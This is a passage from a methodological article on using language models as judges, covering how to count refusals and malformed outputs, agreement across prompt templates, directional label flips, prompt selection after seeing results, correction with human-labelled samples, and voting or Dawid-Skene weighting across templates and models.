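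The requested format may matter even more. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) asked nine OpenAI and Anthropic models for JSON objects that had to follow detailed rules, such as rules on the length of each field. All 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because the model wrapped each object in code-block markers, which the strict parser rejected. In *JudgeSense*, where the same model had to reply with a word or a digit, it produced no malformed outputs on factual accuracy or coherence.

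Verma studied extracting facts from documents rather than judging, but many judges also have to return a JSON object with a rating and an explanation. The system prompt may have affected the failure rate too. Haiku failed on 65% of all attempts with the original prompt, 52% with a firmer instruction about format and 50% with worked examples. The last two groups were small and didn't contain matched questions, so the gap may not come from the prompts. Verma also cites earlier work in which paraphrases made models answer in conversational prose instead of the requested format, even at temperature 0.

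Coverage measured in English may not hold in other languages. In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models judge code comments in English, Dutch, Greek, Polish and Chinese, and found that the judges were unstable across languages. They were studying judging in general rather than missing labels, but their finding is a good reason to measure coverage separately for each language.

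### Counting missing labels as wrong

The strictest rule counts every missing label as an error. It suits applications where a missing label is as bad as a wrong one, and it scores every template on the same items. It also prevents a judge from improving its score by skipping hard cases.

The drawback of counting missing labels as wrong is that it mixes errors of judgement with failures of format. The Llama model that scored 4% earlier under minimal prompts had mostly failed to produce a label, so its score was little evidence of whether it could recognise a positive review. With two options, the rule also scores a missing label lower than a random guess would score on average. Assigning random labels to the comments that Template 2 left unlabelled would raise its expected accuracy from 65.1% to 80.1% without giving the moderator any new information about them.

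If the judge's provider blocks a request in a safety test and the evaluator records UNSAFE, the agent under test gets a worse score because the judge failed to return a verdict. DataRobot wants to avoid this. But if the evaluator marks such cases as inconclusive and then leaves them out, the test becomes easier, because the blocked requests are probably among the most harmful.

Some evaluators may prefer to multiply accuracy by coverage to get a single score. This looks like a compromise, but it gives the same result as counting missing labels as wrong:

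$$\frac{C}{V}\cdot\frac{V}{N}=\frac{C}{N}$$

Multiplying Template 1's 90% accuracy on valid labels by its 95% coverage gives a score of 85.5%. A judge with 95% accuracy and 90% coverage would get the same score but would need a different fix. If accuracy is already calculated over all items, multiplying it by coverage penalises missing labels twice, and Template 2 would score 46%.

### Leaving missing labels out

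Accuracy on valid labels shows how far to trust a label once the judge has given one. This is what matters if people handle the remaining items. It is also a fair estimate of overall accuracy when labels are missing for reasons unrelated to the items, such as a brief network failure.

Leaving out invalid answers can make a model that rarely gives a valid one appear to perform well. Shafiei and colleagues exclude them from their bias scores, which compare a model's decisions with those it made on neutral versions of the same dilemmas. In one set of runs, where the prompts didn't describe the consequences of each choice, Gemma-2-9B had a bias of exactly zero for men, women and non-binary people. But it seems to have given valid decisions on the neutral versions of only about ten of the 100 dilemmas in those runs, so the zeros are almost meaningless.

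Shafiei and colleagues report how often answers were missing, and excluded Command-R7B from their bias results because its rate was 91.3%. That is better than publishing a score based on the few answers left, but a reader who looks only at the bias results won't see that the model failed the test in a different way.

Leaving out refusals is especially questionable when the evaluator wants to measure the effect of wording, because the wording may affect whether the judge answers. The change being tested then partly determines which items remain, and the judge may look stable on them because the unstable ones have dropped out.

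### Treating a missing label as another label

An evaluator can instead add "refused" or "no valid answer" to the list of labels, as Errica and colleagues did with their extra class. No items drop out, and a judge that refuses under one template but not another counts as unstable, which is how anyone relying on it would see it.

Bellibatlu and colleagues reject this rule because a judge that refused everything would have perfect agreement. But a judge that always answered YES would too, and they accept that case as a known limit of measuring agreement. Readers could recognise the problem if 0% coverage were reported next to the perfect score. The rule works less well for malformed outputs, because it would count two unreadable answers as agreement even if they favoured different options.

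### Retrying

Retrying fixes many failures. Verma sent the validation error back to the model and allowed up to three further tries. Of Haiku's 475 failed first attempts, 240 led to a valid answer on the second attempt and 451 did so by the last, so coverage rose from 0% to 95%. This is worthwhile for a company that only needs a readable answer, but each completed run needed three valid objects and took 9.36 attempts on average.

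A better parser would have avoided some of these retries. When Verma removed the code-block symbols from Haiku's 640 wrapped outputs, 45% passed. The others broke another rule, usually a length limit, but the error message didn't include this because the parser had stopped at the symbols. In the 24 cases that never passed, the same field was too long in the first and last attempts. Verma suggests removing the symbols before checking the object, so that the model gets a useful error message, but has not tested whether this reduces the number of retries.

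If an evaluator adds an error message to a retry, the prompt changes, so the final label belongs to a different template from the one being tested. Resending the identical prompt avoids this, but at temperature 0 it will often produce the same failure.

Retrying refusals is harder to defend. If a judge answers a certain question only 20% of the time, four attempts will produce an answer in 59% of cases. The higher coverage hides that the judge usually declines, and it depends on how many attempts the evaluator allowed. A study that uses retries should therefore state the retry limit, apply it equally to every template and report coverage after both the first and last attempts.

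### Forcing a choice

Constrained decoding prevents malformed outputs by setting the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero, so the model chooses its next token from the rest. For a yes-or-no question, it can only return YES or NO. Every completed answer is then readable, though the provider may still block the request.

Longer formats are less certain. Verma notes that the available tools support different sets of rules, and that some checks, such as whether two fields agree, can't run during decoding. Verma also cites evidence that strict formats can make a model's reasoning worse. A judge that must begin with YES or NO can't reason in its reply before it decides.

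A forced label also may not reflect a judgement. Even if a judge was about to refuse, or to explain that neither passage is relevant, the software extracts A or B. This is like comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers when all of them are tiny. Forced answers from Gemma-2-9B would have filled nearly all the gaps in the direct version of the bias test, but many of the dilemmas probably gave no basis for a yes or a no. If the original probabilities are available, the evaluator should report how much probability the permitted options had before the constraint, because 100% coverage alone shows only that the constraint worked.

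### Agreement when one or both labels are missing

The same choices affect stability. Suppose an evaluator gives 100 items to a judge under two templates. For 70 items, both outputs are valid, and 63 of these pairs agree. The judge refuses both requests for 10 items and one request for another 12. The remaining 8 pairs contain a malformed output but no refusal.

| Rule | Agreeing pairs | Pairs counted | Agreement |
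|---|---|---|---|
| Count only pairs with two valid labels | 63 | 70 | 0.90 |
| Also count malformed pairs, as disagreements | 63 | 78 | 0.81 |
| Treat refusal as a label and malformed pairs as disagreements | 73 | 100 | 0.73 |
| Treat every missing label as a disagreement | 63 | 100 | 0.63 |

The same 200 outputs give an agreement of 0.90 or 0.63, depending on how outputs without a valid label are counted. Reported separately, the two figures would seem to describe very different judges. If every output had had a valid label, agreement could have been anywhere from 0.63 to 0.93.

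Bellibatlu and colleagues use the second rule, which gives 0.81 here. They remove refusals because the provider stopped the judge before it could give a verdict, so there aren't two verdicts that could conflict. They keep malformed outputs because the model completed an answer that the parser couldn't read. This reasoning isn't entirely convincing, since an unreadable answer doesn't show a conflict either and may contain the same verdict as the other output. A better defence is that the new wording left no usable label, which is a real problem for anyone who needs one, but this applies equally to refusals.

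The paper's wording is also inconsistent. It states that pairs with a malformed output remain in the calculation, and then that the score uses only pairs with two verdicts. The published results support the first statement. On factual accuracy and coherence, 13 results include malformed outputs, and in all 13 the agreement rate corresponds to a whole number of items out of 250. Excluding pairs would have made the totals smaller, and the rates would then be unlikely to all match whole numbers out of 250.

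This rule makes some judges look less consistent in their verdicts than they were. Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts on factual accuracy agreed on 198 of 250 items (0.792). But 57 of its 500 outputs were malformed, affecting at least 29 items, so more than half of its 52 recorded disagreements involved a malformed output. On the items with two readable verdicts, agreement was about 0.90 or higher.

### What happened to Claude Sonnet's relevance verdicts

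Bellibatlu and colleagues define two more rates for refusals. The refusal discordance rate is the share of pairs in which the judge refused exactly one of the two requests, and the consistent refusal rate is the share in which it refused both. In the example, these are 12% and 10%. A judge with a high discordance rate is sensitive to wording even if its verdicts never conflict.

Both rates for Sonnet's relevance verdicts follow from other figures in the paper. Sonnet judged 500 pairs of passages (250 items in both orders) under two wordings, and the published rates imply these counts:

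| Outcome | One wording | The other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 251 | 332 |
| Refused | 127 | 122 |
| Malformed | 122 | 46 |
| Coverage | 50.2% | 66.4% |

The 249 refusals make up 24.9% of the 1,000 calls, slightly more than the 24.7% given in the paper. They affected 130 of the 500 comparisons, so Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 comparisons and only one wording in 11. This gives a refusal discordance rate of 2.2% of the 500 comparisons. Refusals depended almost entirely on the query and passages, while the number of malformed outputs depended heavily on the wording.

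Sonnet's agreement across wordings was 0.584, by far the lowest of the 25 judges on this task, mainly because labels were missing rather than conflicting. That score means 216 agreements among the 370 comparisons without a refusal. One wording produced only 251 valid labels, so at most 251 comparisons can have had two. When Sonnet gave two valid labels, they therefore matched at least 86% of the time. Bellibatlu and colleagues' worst-case bounds, 0.486 to 0.746, imply 243 agreements instead of 216, which would raise this to at least 97%.

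Sonnet's agreement with itself on identical prompts supports this reading. It was 0.685 under one wording and 0.893 under the other, each almost exactly the share of readable outputs among the requests Sonnet didn't refuse. Bellibatlu and colleagues also conclude that this result can't be read as sensitivity to wording, and they leave it out of their comparison of judges.

To check whether refusals had distorted the comparison between the three Claude models, they recalculated the loss from rewording on the 187 of 250 items that all three had answered under both wordings. The estimates changed by at most 0.008, which suggests that refusals had little effect. However, the 187 items apparently still include malformed outputs, because Sonnet's coverage was too low for it to have given valid labels under both wordings on that many items. The check also can't show how Sonnet would have judged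 the other 63 items.

### What a coverage report should contain

A study should report how many items it planned and how many it attempted, then count the valid labels, refusals, malformed outputs and technical failures under each template. If "unsure" was a permitted answer, it needs its own count. The study should also describe how the parser maps an output to a label, how it recognises a refusal and how many retries it allows. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether changing the parser or changing the provider would improve a judge's 80% coverage.

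A report should give accuracy on valid labels alongside both the share of all attempted items labelled correctly and the worst-case upper bound. For agreement, it should give the number of pairs with two valid labels, one or none, and the number of items all the templates share. The rule for missing labels must be the same for reworded and repeated prompts. If malformed outputs count as disagreements in one comparison but not in the other, their difference no longer measures the effect of wording.

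Reporting coverage by topic, language and gold label shows which kinds of items most often lack a valid label. A moderator may accept 95% coverage overall, but not if the missing 5% includes half of the threats. Models below a minimum coverage should stay in the table with their coverage but no accuracy score, so that readers can see why they are not ranked.

Publishing the raw outputs also helps, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did with more than 31,000 records. Someone who disagrees with how they treated refusals can then apply another rule without paying to generate the verdicts again.

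## Do unstable verdicts change the conclusions drawn from them?

Some researchers argue that flips rarely affect a study's totals, because they go in both directions and largely cancel out in averages. In *GPT as a measurement tool*, Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026) tested GPT on more than 1,000 labelling and rating tasks that people had also done, and found that the results did not depend on the exact prompting strategy. They disclose that OpenAI, which employs one of them, supported the research.

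Others argue that flips often lean one way. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) warn in *Large Language Models* that seemingly harmless choices of model or prompt can produce very different estimates, and that researchers can't assess the errors without a validation sample. Even when flips cancel out, some people still have their comments wrongly removed.

### Random and directional flips

Suppose Template A labels 200 of 1,000 comments toxic, and Template B labels 60 of the 1,000 differently. If 30 flips go each way, both templates give a toxicity rate of 20%. If 50 comments change from harmless to toxic and only 10 change back, Template B gives a rate of 24%. Agreement is 94% in both cases, so the evaluator has to count the flips in each direction to tell the cases apart.

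Random flips don't always cancel out either. If every label has a 5% chance of flipping, about 10 of the 200 toxic comments get labelled harmless, but about 40 of the 800 harmless ones get labelled toxic. The toxic share measured with template B is then 23% instead of 20%. Harmful content is usually rare, so random flips tend to inflate its share.

Many studies compare groups, which raises a further problem. If a share $s$ of a group's comments is truly toxic, and the judge misses a share $m$ of the toxic ones and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones, it will on average flag

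$$q=s(1-m)+(1-s)f$$

When the miss rate $m$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ are the same in two groups, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by $1-m-f$. With 10% misses and 5% false alarms, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8.5. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) likewise warns that random error weakens associations, while systematic error biases estimates in one direction.

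If a judge's error rates differ between two groups, its verdicts can show a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose that 10% of comments about sport and 10% of comments about politics are toxic, and the judge misses a tenth of the toxic comments in both groups. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless sport comments and 10% of the harmless political ones, the measured toxicity rates are 13.5% for sport and 18% for politics. With 2,000 comments in each group, this false difference would be highly significant in a standard test, and labelling more comments would only make it look more certain.

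### Opposite errors from the same judge

The type of error a judge makes can depend on which letter stands for which answer. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, combined seven safety benchmarks into one task, in which the judge answers (A) to flag a text and (B) to leave it alone. Each benchmark supplies about 200 texts, roughly half of them harmful. Hu tested four open models on three of the benchmarks with two changes to the template. One paraphrased the policy, and the other swapped the two letters. The table shows some of the results in per cent, with false alarms before the slash and misses after it.

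| Model and benchmark | Original | Letters swapped | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics (moral and immoral actions) | 26 / 6 | 4 / 46 | 30 / 6 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3 / 80 | 73 / 2 | 6 / 50 |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard (harmful and benign requests) | 5 / 33 | 31 / 9 | 17 / 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest (safe requests that look unsafe, and unsafe ones) | 97 / 0 | 33 / 3 | 49 / 1 |

Gemma-2-9B came first in Hu's main ranking, yet swapping the letters turned its errors on Ethics from mostly false alarms into mostly misses. Accuracy changed much less, falling from about 84% to 75% for Gemma and staying at roughly 60% for OLMo, whose errors on the same benchmark reversed almost completely. Random noise is unlikely to explain these shifts, because error rates barely changed between runs with different random seeds.

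The swap reversed the main type of error in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Hu attributes this to a bias towards one answer position. Gemma flagged less often on all three benchmarks once (A) no longer meant "flag", which fits a preference for (A).

The paraphrase reversed the main type of error in only one combination, but this is a weak test of stability. For example, Llama's errors on XSTest were still mostly false alarms after the paraphrase, even though their rate had halved.

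If 5% of a platform's texts were harmful and Gemma made errors at its Ethics rates, it would flag 29% of all texts with the original letters and 6.5% with the swapped ones. The second figure is much closer to the true share, but the swapped version would miss almost half of the harmful texts. It would still do less damage overall unless a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

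### One category, three different shares

In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, Murin (2026) had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, read hospital discharge summaries and choose the reasons for admission from 47 categories. One prompt explained the task in prose, another asked the model to quote the summary before answering, and a third was a questionnaire. All three prompts used the same categories, but they differed in structure and were not paraphrases of each other.

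One category covered symptoms under investigation that fitted nowhere more specific. In a sample of 6,500 summaries, the model assigned it to 15.5% with the questionnaire, 9.3% with the prose prompt and 5.1% with the quotation prompt. Flips that cancel out can't produce such a gap. At least 676 summaries must have received the category with the questionnaire but not with the quotation prompt. The model ran at temperature 0, and the gap remained when Murin adjusted for the number of categories each prompt produced per summary.

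If a hospital used these figures to plan its diagnostic services, its estimate of demand would vary threefold depending on which figure it chose. Murin had no human labels, so the study can't show which figure is closest to the truth.

Other disagreements in the same study mattered less. The model also answered 17 questions, such as whether a patient had acute kidney injury, with "yes", "no" or "not documented". About 69% of the disagreements across prompts were between "no" and "not documented". A study that only counts patients with a condition can merge those two answers, which removes these disagreements.

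### Labels that move by one level

In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate, from 0 to 3, how far current technology could take over 18,797 work tasks in 124 economies. Tasks rated 2 or 3 count as exposed to automation. To test sensitivity to wording, they had another model paraphrase the prompt three times and applied each version to 1,000 tasks, without naming a country. Under the three paraphrases, 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3% of the binary labels (exposed or not) stayed the same, and between 96% and 98% of tasks stayed within one level of their original rating.

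Most of the changes were therefore small, but even a single-step move from level 1 to level 2 changes the binary label. The effect on the total depends on the direction of the flips, which agreement rates don't show. Half of the 1,000 tasks were originally labelled exposed. That share would become about 34% or 66% if all the flips under the third paraphrase went the same way, and would stay at 50% if they were evenly split.

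Some evidence suggests that the changes were not independent noise. The ratings from all three paraphrases were within one level of each other for 99.8% of tasks, so they agreed with each other more than with the original. The paraphrases may share something the original lacks. Garg and colleagues do not report rerunning the original prompt, so some of the changes may still be noise.

The broadest conclusion, that exposure varies widely between countries, probably doesn't depend on the prompt's wording. The share of tasks exposed ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, a gap far larger than most shifts that rewording could plausibly cause. The ranking of countries with similar shares is less certain.

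Changing the model can undermine conclusions of this kind even more. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three leading models apply the same scoring guide to the same tasks, and average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. In a later analysis of US counties, the estimated effect ranged from significantly negative to insignificantly positive, depending on the model. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalysed an experiment on pupils' science writing with eight models as markers. The conclusion held, but the estimated benefit ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

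### How often the statistical conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) use "LLM hacking" to mean reaching a wrong conclusion because of how the researcher set up the model, whether by accident or on purpose. To measure how often this happens, they collected 37 labelling tasks from published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

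They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether both gave a significant difference in the same direction. The table gives the error rates in per cent. The last column averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect and the error rate for those where they did.

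| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 | 50.3 |
| Random labels | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 | 52.6 |

The false positives are the strongest evidence that errors don't simply cancel out. Random labels produced few of them because their errors were unrelated to the groups being compared. The models produced about three times as many, so their errors probably differed between the groups. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite scoring 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy.

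These rates somewhat overstate the harm, because they count a result as wrong even when the difference is trivial, such as $p=0.06$ with the human labels and $p=0.04$ with the model's. False positives peaked at nearly 70% for hypotheses close to the significance threshold. But Baumann and colleagues also found substantial error rates far from the threshold, and they report that their estimates hold up when they allow for uncertainty in the human results.

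The study provides less evidence about the effect of wording alone. In a regression that predicted wrong conclusions, two prompt features, the presence of examples and the level of detail, accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. But the regression explained only 15% of the total variance, and neither feature captures differences between paraphrases.

The results are also compatible with much of what Asirvatham and colleagues found a few months later. A small shift in one direction hardly affects how well labels match human ones overall, but it can turn a non-significant difference between groups into a statistically significant one.

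### Choosing a template after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several templates and reports the one with the most interesting result will often report a false finding. If there is no real effect and each template has a probability $\alpha$ of producing a significant result, the probability that at least one of $k$ templates does so is

$$1-(1-\alpha)^k$$

assuming that the results are independent. At the usual $\alpha=0.05$, this is 23% for five templates and 64% for twenty. Templates applied to the same texts give correlated results, which lowers these figures. The judge's errors can raise them again, since $\alpha$ was about 26% for GPT-4o in Baumann and colleagues' tests.

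For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect in the human labels, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that gave a significant result. They could hide a real effect in 98.1% of cases and reverse one in 68.3%. In their summary, they attribute these results to "a handful of prompt paraphrases", but they searched across all 18 models, some of them very weak, and only 36% of the prompts were paraphrases they had generated. With the seven best models, they could still produce a false positive in 69.7% of cases.

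Even a researcher acting in good faith selects on the outcome by rewriting a prompt until the results "look sensible", and readers of the finished paper see only one reasonable template. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results of every combination they tried. It is safer to choose a template by its accuracy on a separate set of human-labelled texts before running the main analysis.

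### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Researchers can correct a biased total without finding a perfect template. They have people label a random sample of the texts, measure how far the judge is off in that sample, and adjust the total accordingly. With $N$ texts, judge's labels $\hat Y_i$ (1 for toxic, 0 for harmless) and human labels $Y_i$ for a random sample $S$ of $n$ texts, the corrected share is

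$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat Y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}(Y_i-\hat Y_i)$$

Suppose a judge flags 24% of 10,000 comments under Template B. In a random sample of 500, it flags 25% and people flag 21%, a difference of 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 24 − 4 = 20%. Under Template A, it flags 18% of all comments and 18.6% of the same sample, 2.4 points fewer than people do, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 2.4 = 20.4%. The correction reduces the difference between the templates from 6 points to 0.4.

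Two related methods, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, extend this idea to regressions and other analyses. *A Methodological Guide* provides worked examples with free software for both. Design-based supervised learning replaces each label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde Y_i=\hat Y_i+\frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i-\hat Y_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled text $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the text entered the human sample. Since $R_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the average of $\tilde Y_i$ over all possible samples is $Y_i$, however inaccurate the judge is. As Baumann and colleagues explain, the method requires only that each $\pi_i$ is known and is not zero or extremely close to zero.

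Comments needn't all have the same probability of being checked. A researcher could have people check half of the comments on which two templates disagree and 2% of the rest, as long as the formula uses those probabilities. Checking only the disputed comments would break the rule, because the others would have no chance of being checked. The correction can also remove the bias from missing labels if the researcher gives the unlabelled comments provisional labels and includes them in the sampling.

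How much precision the judge's labels add depends on their accuracy. In the example, suppose the judge makes 30 false alarms and 10 misses in the sample of 500 under Template B. The standard error of the corrected share is then about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 1,000 human labels. But if only 5% of comments were toxic and the judge mislabelled 10% of all comments, the basic correction would be less precise than using the human labels alone.

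This helps explain a disagreement about whether the correction is worthwhile. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites Ludwig and colleagues' result that combining human and model labels can be more precise than using human labels alone, especially when the judge is reliable. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false positives, and that one method reached the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. However, the corrections raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, although about 20% were still wrong.

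### Why agreement between templates can't replace the human sample

Using a second template as the check, instead of human labels, would save money but would not give us an estimate of the true share. If we put Template B's labels in the formula in place of the human ones, the corrected estimate for Template A becomes an estimate of the share we would get from Template B.

Adding more templates doesn't correct an error that occurs under all of them. If a judge treats every quoted slur as an attack, it may flag the same comments under each of five paraphrases and overstate the share of toxic comments by the same amount each time. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that agreement across prompts and models can reflect shared errors, which is why they also compared their ratings with data on actual technology use, such as the use of industrial robots.

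*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation* recommends combining labels from several prompts and models to reduce random error, so that a smaller human sample is enough. It still advises having experts label 5–10% of the texts. A fixed percentage is a crude guide, though, because precision depends mainly on the number of human labels. Five per cent is 50 texts in a collection of 1,000 and 62,500 in a collection of 1.25 million.

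The correction also doesn't change the individual verdicts. A moderator who knows that a judge overstates the toxic share by four percentage points still doesn't know which comments it flagged by mistake.

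## Should conflicting verdicts be put to a vote or withheld?

Human labels can correct a total, but a moderator must still decide how to handle a comment that is labelled toxic under Template A and harmless under Template B. A majority vote over several templates cancels mistakes that only one or two of them make, and it gives nearly every comment a verdict. Weighting the votes can improve on this if some templates are better than others. Keeping the full count, such as three votes to two, records how divided the templates were, which a single label does not. Withholding the verdict avoids acting on a guess, and a person or a stronger model may settle the case. How well these methods work depends mainly on whether the templates make mistakes on the same items.

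### An example with five templates

Suppose that there are two labels, that five templates each label 80% of items correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three templates are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^{k}\,0.2^{5-k}=0.942$$

An evaluator who wants fewer errors can require four or five matching votes and withhold the other verdicts. This deliberately lowers coverage.

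Now suppose that every template misjudges the same 10% of items, perhaps because they quote a slur that the judge mistakes for an attack, and that errors on the other items remain independent. If each template is still 80% accurate overall, it must be right on 88.9% of the other items.

| Rule | Accuracy, independent errors | Coverage | Accuracy, 10% mislead all | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
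| One template | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Majority | 94.2% | 100% | 89.0% | 100% |
| At least four matching votes | 99.1% | 74.4% | 89.0% | 91.2% |
| Five matching votes | 99.9% | 32.8% | 83.3% | 59.9% |

Voting still helps in the second case, but requiring unanimity now makes the remaining verdicts less accurate. The misleading items always get five matching votes, so the rule keeps all of them. It discards the items on which the templates split, though the majority is right on 97% of them. Human reviewers who saw only the split votes would read 40% of the items and find less than a tenth of the majority's errors.

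### Why templates of one model share their mistakes

All five templates show the same comment to the same model, so gaps in its knowledge affect them all.

The flip rate shows how far two templates share their errors. With two labels, their verdicts differ exactly when one of them is wrong. If both have error rate $e$ and they disagree on a share $F$ of the items, the correlation between their errors is

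$$\rho=1-\frac{F}{2e(1-e)}$$

On a two-label task, two templates with 80% accuracy would disagree on 32% of items if their errors were independent. Flip rates on such tasks are often far lower. At the same accuracy, a flip rate of 5% would mean an error correlation of 0.84.

A low flip rate also limits how much voting can improve accuracy. With five templates and two labels, the majority verdict can be more accurate than the average template by at most two thirds of the flip rate, or 3.3 percentage points when the flip rate is 5%.

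Statisticians often convert the correlation into a number of independent votes, using a formula that Kish developed for surveys:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the example with misleading items, the correlation $\rho$ is 0.44, so the five templates are equivalent to 1.8 independent votes. If $\rho$ were 0.84, they would be equivalent to 1.1. This equivalent number of votes measures the precision of the average vote and does not predict the accuracy of the majority.

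That warning comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which also provides some direct evidence on prompts. Five small open models compared pairs of chatbot replies under two prompts, one asking which reply was better and the other asking for ratings first. The errors of the ten model-prompt combinations had an average correlation of 0.21, so their ten votes provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

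Their figures imply that, on one dataset, a single model's errors under the two prompts were less correlated (about 0.14) than the errors of different models (0.21). On another dataset, they were more correlated (about 0.39, compared with 0.20). Changing the prompt's structure can therefore diversify a judge's errors, at least for weak judges like these, which averaged 63% accuracy on the first dataset. A paraphrase changes the prompt much less and will probably diversify the errors less.

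### Panels of different models

Using different models instead of different templates adds fewer independent votes than the number of models suggests, because the models' errors are correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the most common one served as the gold label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

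The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items, while a majority of independent judges with the same error rates would have been right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but an evaluator needs gold labels to identify the best judge.

Kohli also reworded the instructions for all nine judges, which left the number of votes at 2.17. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. These tests show that the correlation between models doesn't come from one particular prompt, but they don't measure the correlation between templates of one model.

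Agreement among the judges still gave some indication of accuracy. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority on the other items. At least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so the 90.9% is a strict estimate, and some of the "errors" were labels that many people had also chosen. Even on those 179 items, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

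More accurate judges can have more strongly correlated errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the right reply in 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Mistakes in the gold labels may explain part of this correlation, because a wrong label causes every judge that chose the right reply to be marked wrong.

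Other panels show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a majority vote of fifteen models and 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 confident errors by a specialised judge, and a jury of three language models repeated 82 of them.

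### Weighting votes by estimated reliability

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate how reliable each rater is without knowing any correct answers. To apply it to templates, let $x_{ik}$ be the label of item $i$ under template $k$. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a guess at $T_{ic}$, the probability that item $i$ truly belongs to class $c$. The share of templates that gave it that label will do.
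2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate how common each class is and how often each template gives label $l$ to items of class $c$:

$$p_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i T_{ic},\qquad \pi^{(k)}_{cl}=\frac{\sum_i T_{ic}\,\mathbf{1}[x_{ik}=l]}{\sum_i T_{ic}}$$

3. Use these estimates to update the guess for every item:

$$T_{ic}=\frac{p_c\prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{c\,x_{ik}}}{\sum_{c'}p_{c'}\prod_k \pi^{(k)}_{c'x_{ik}}}$$

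4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then give each item its most probable label.

Suppose the method estimates that 20% of comments are toxic, that Template A flags 90% of toxic comments and 5% of harmless ones, and that B and C each flag 60% and 20%. If A flags a comment and B and C don't, the two products in step 3 are 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288 for toxic and 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0256 for harmless. The probability that the comment is toxic is then 53%, so A's verdict overrides the other two.

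Multiplying the votes in step 3 assumes that the templates err independently within each class. When they share errors, the method overestimates their accuracy because they agree even when they are wrong. In the example with misleading items, if both labels are equally common, it would estimate each template's accuracy at about 90%, when the true figure is 80%. It would then assign unanimous verdicts a more than 99.99% probability of being correct, although one in six of them is wrong.

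Kohli tried the method on four datasets. It lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7% on one, raised it from 88.7% to 89.5% on another and made almost no difference on the other two. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on gold labels gained at most 0.2 points, but this barely tested weighting, because the judges' accuracies on the first dataset ranged only from 64% to 72%. Five votes therefore always outweighed four, and the weights could only break ties.

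If templates err independently and the two labels are equally common, the best weight for a template with accuracy $a$ is $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. This gives a 90% accurate template more than five times the weight of a 60% accurate one. Paraphrases rarely differ that much in accuracy. When Subasic and colleagues compared the scores from five prompts with human scores on three datasets, the best prompt's correlation with the human scores was at most 0.02 higher than the original prompt's. Weighting is more likely to help when the templates differ in structure.

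### What template ensembles achieve in tests

The same study compared several ways to combine the five ratings. The table gives the correlation with human scores.

| Method | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
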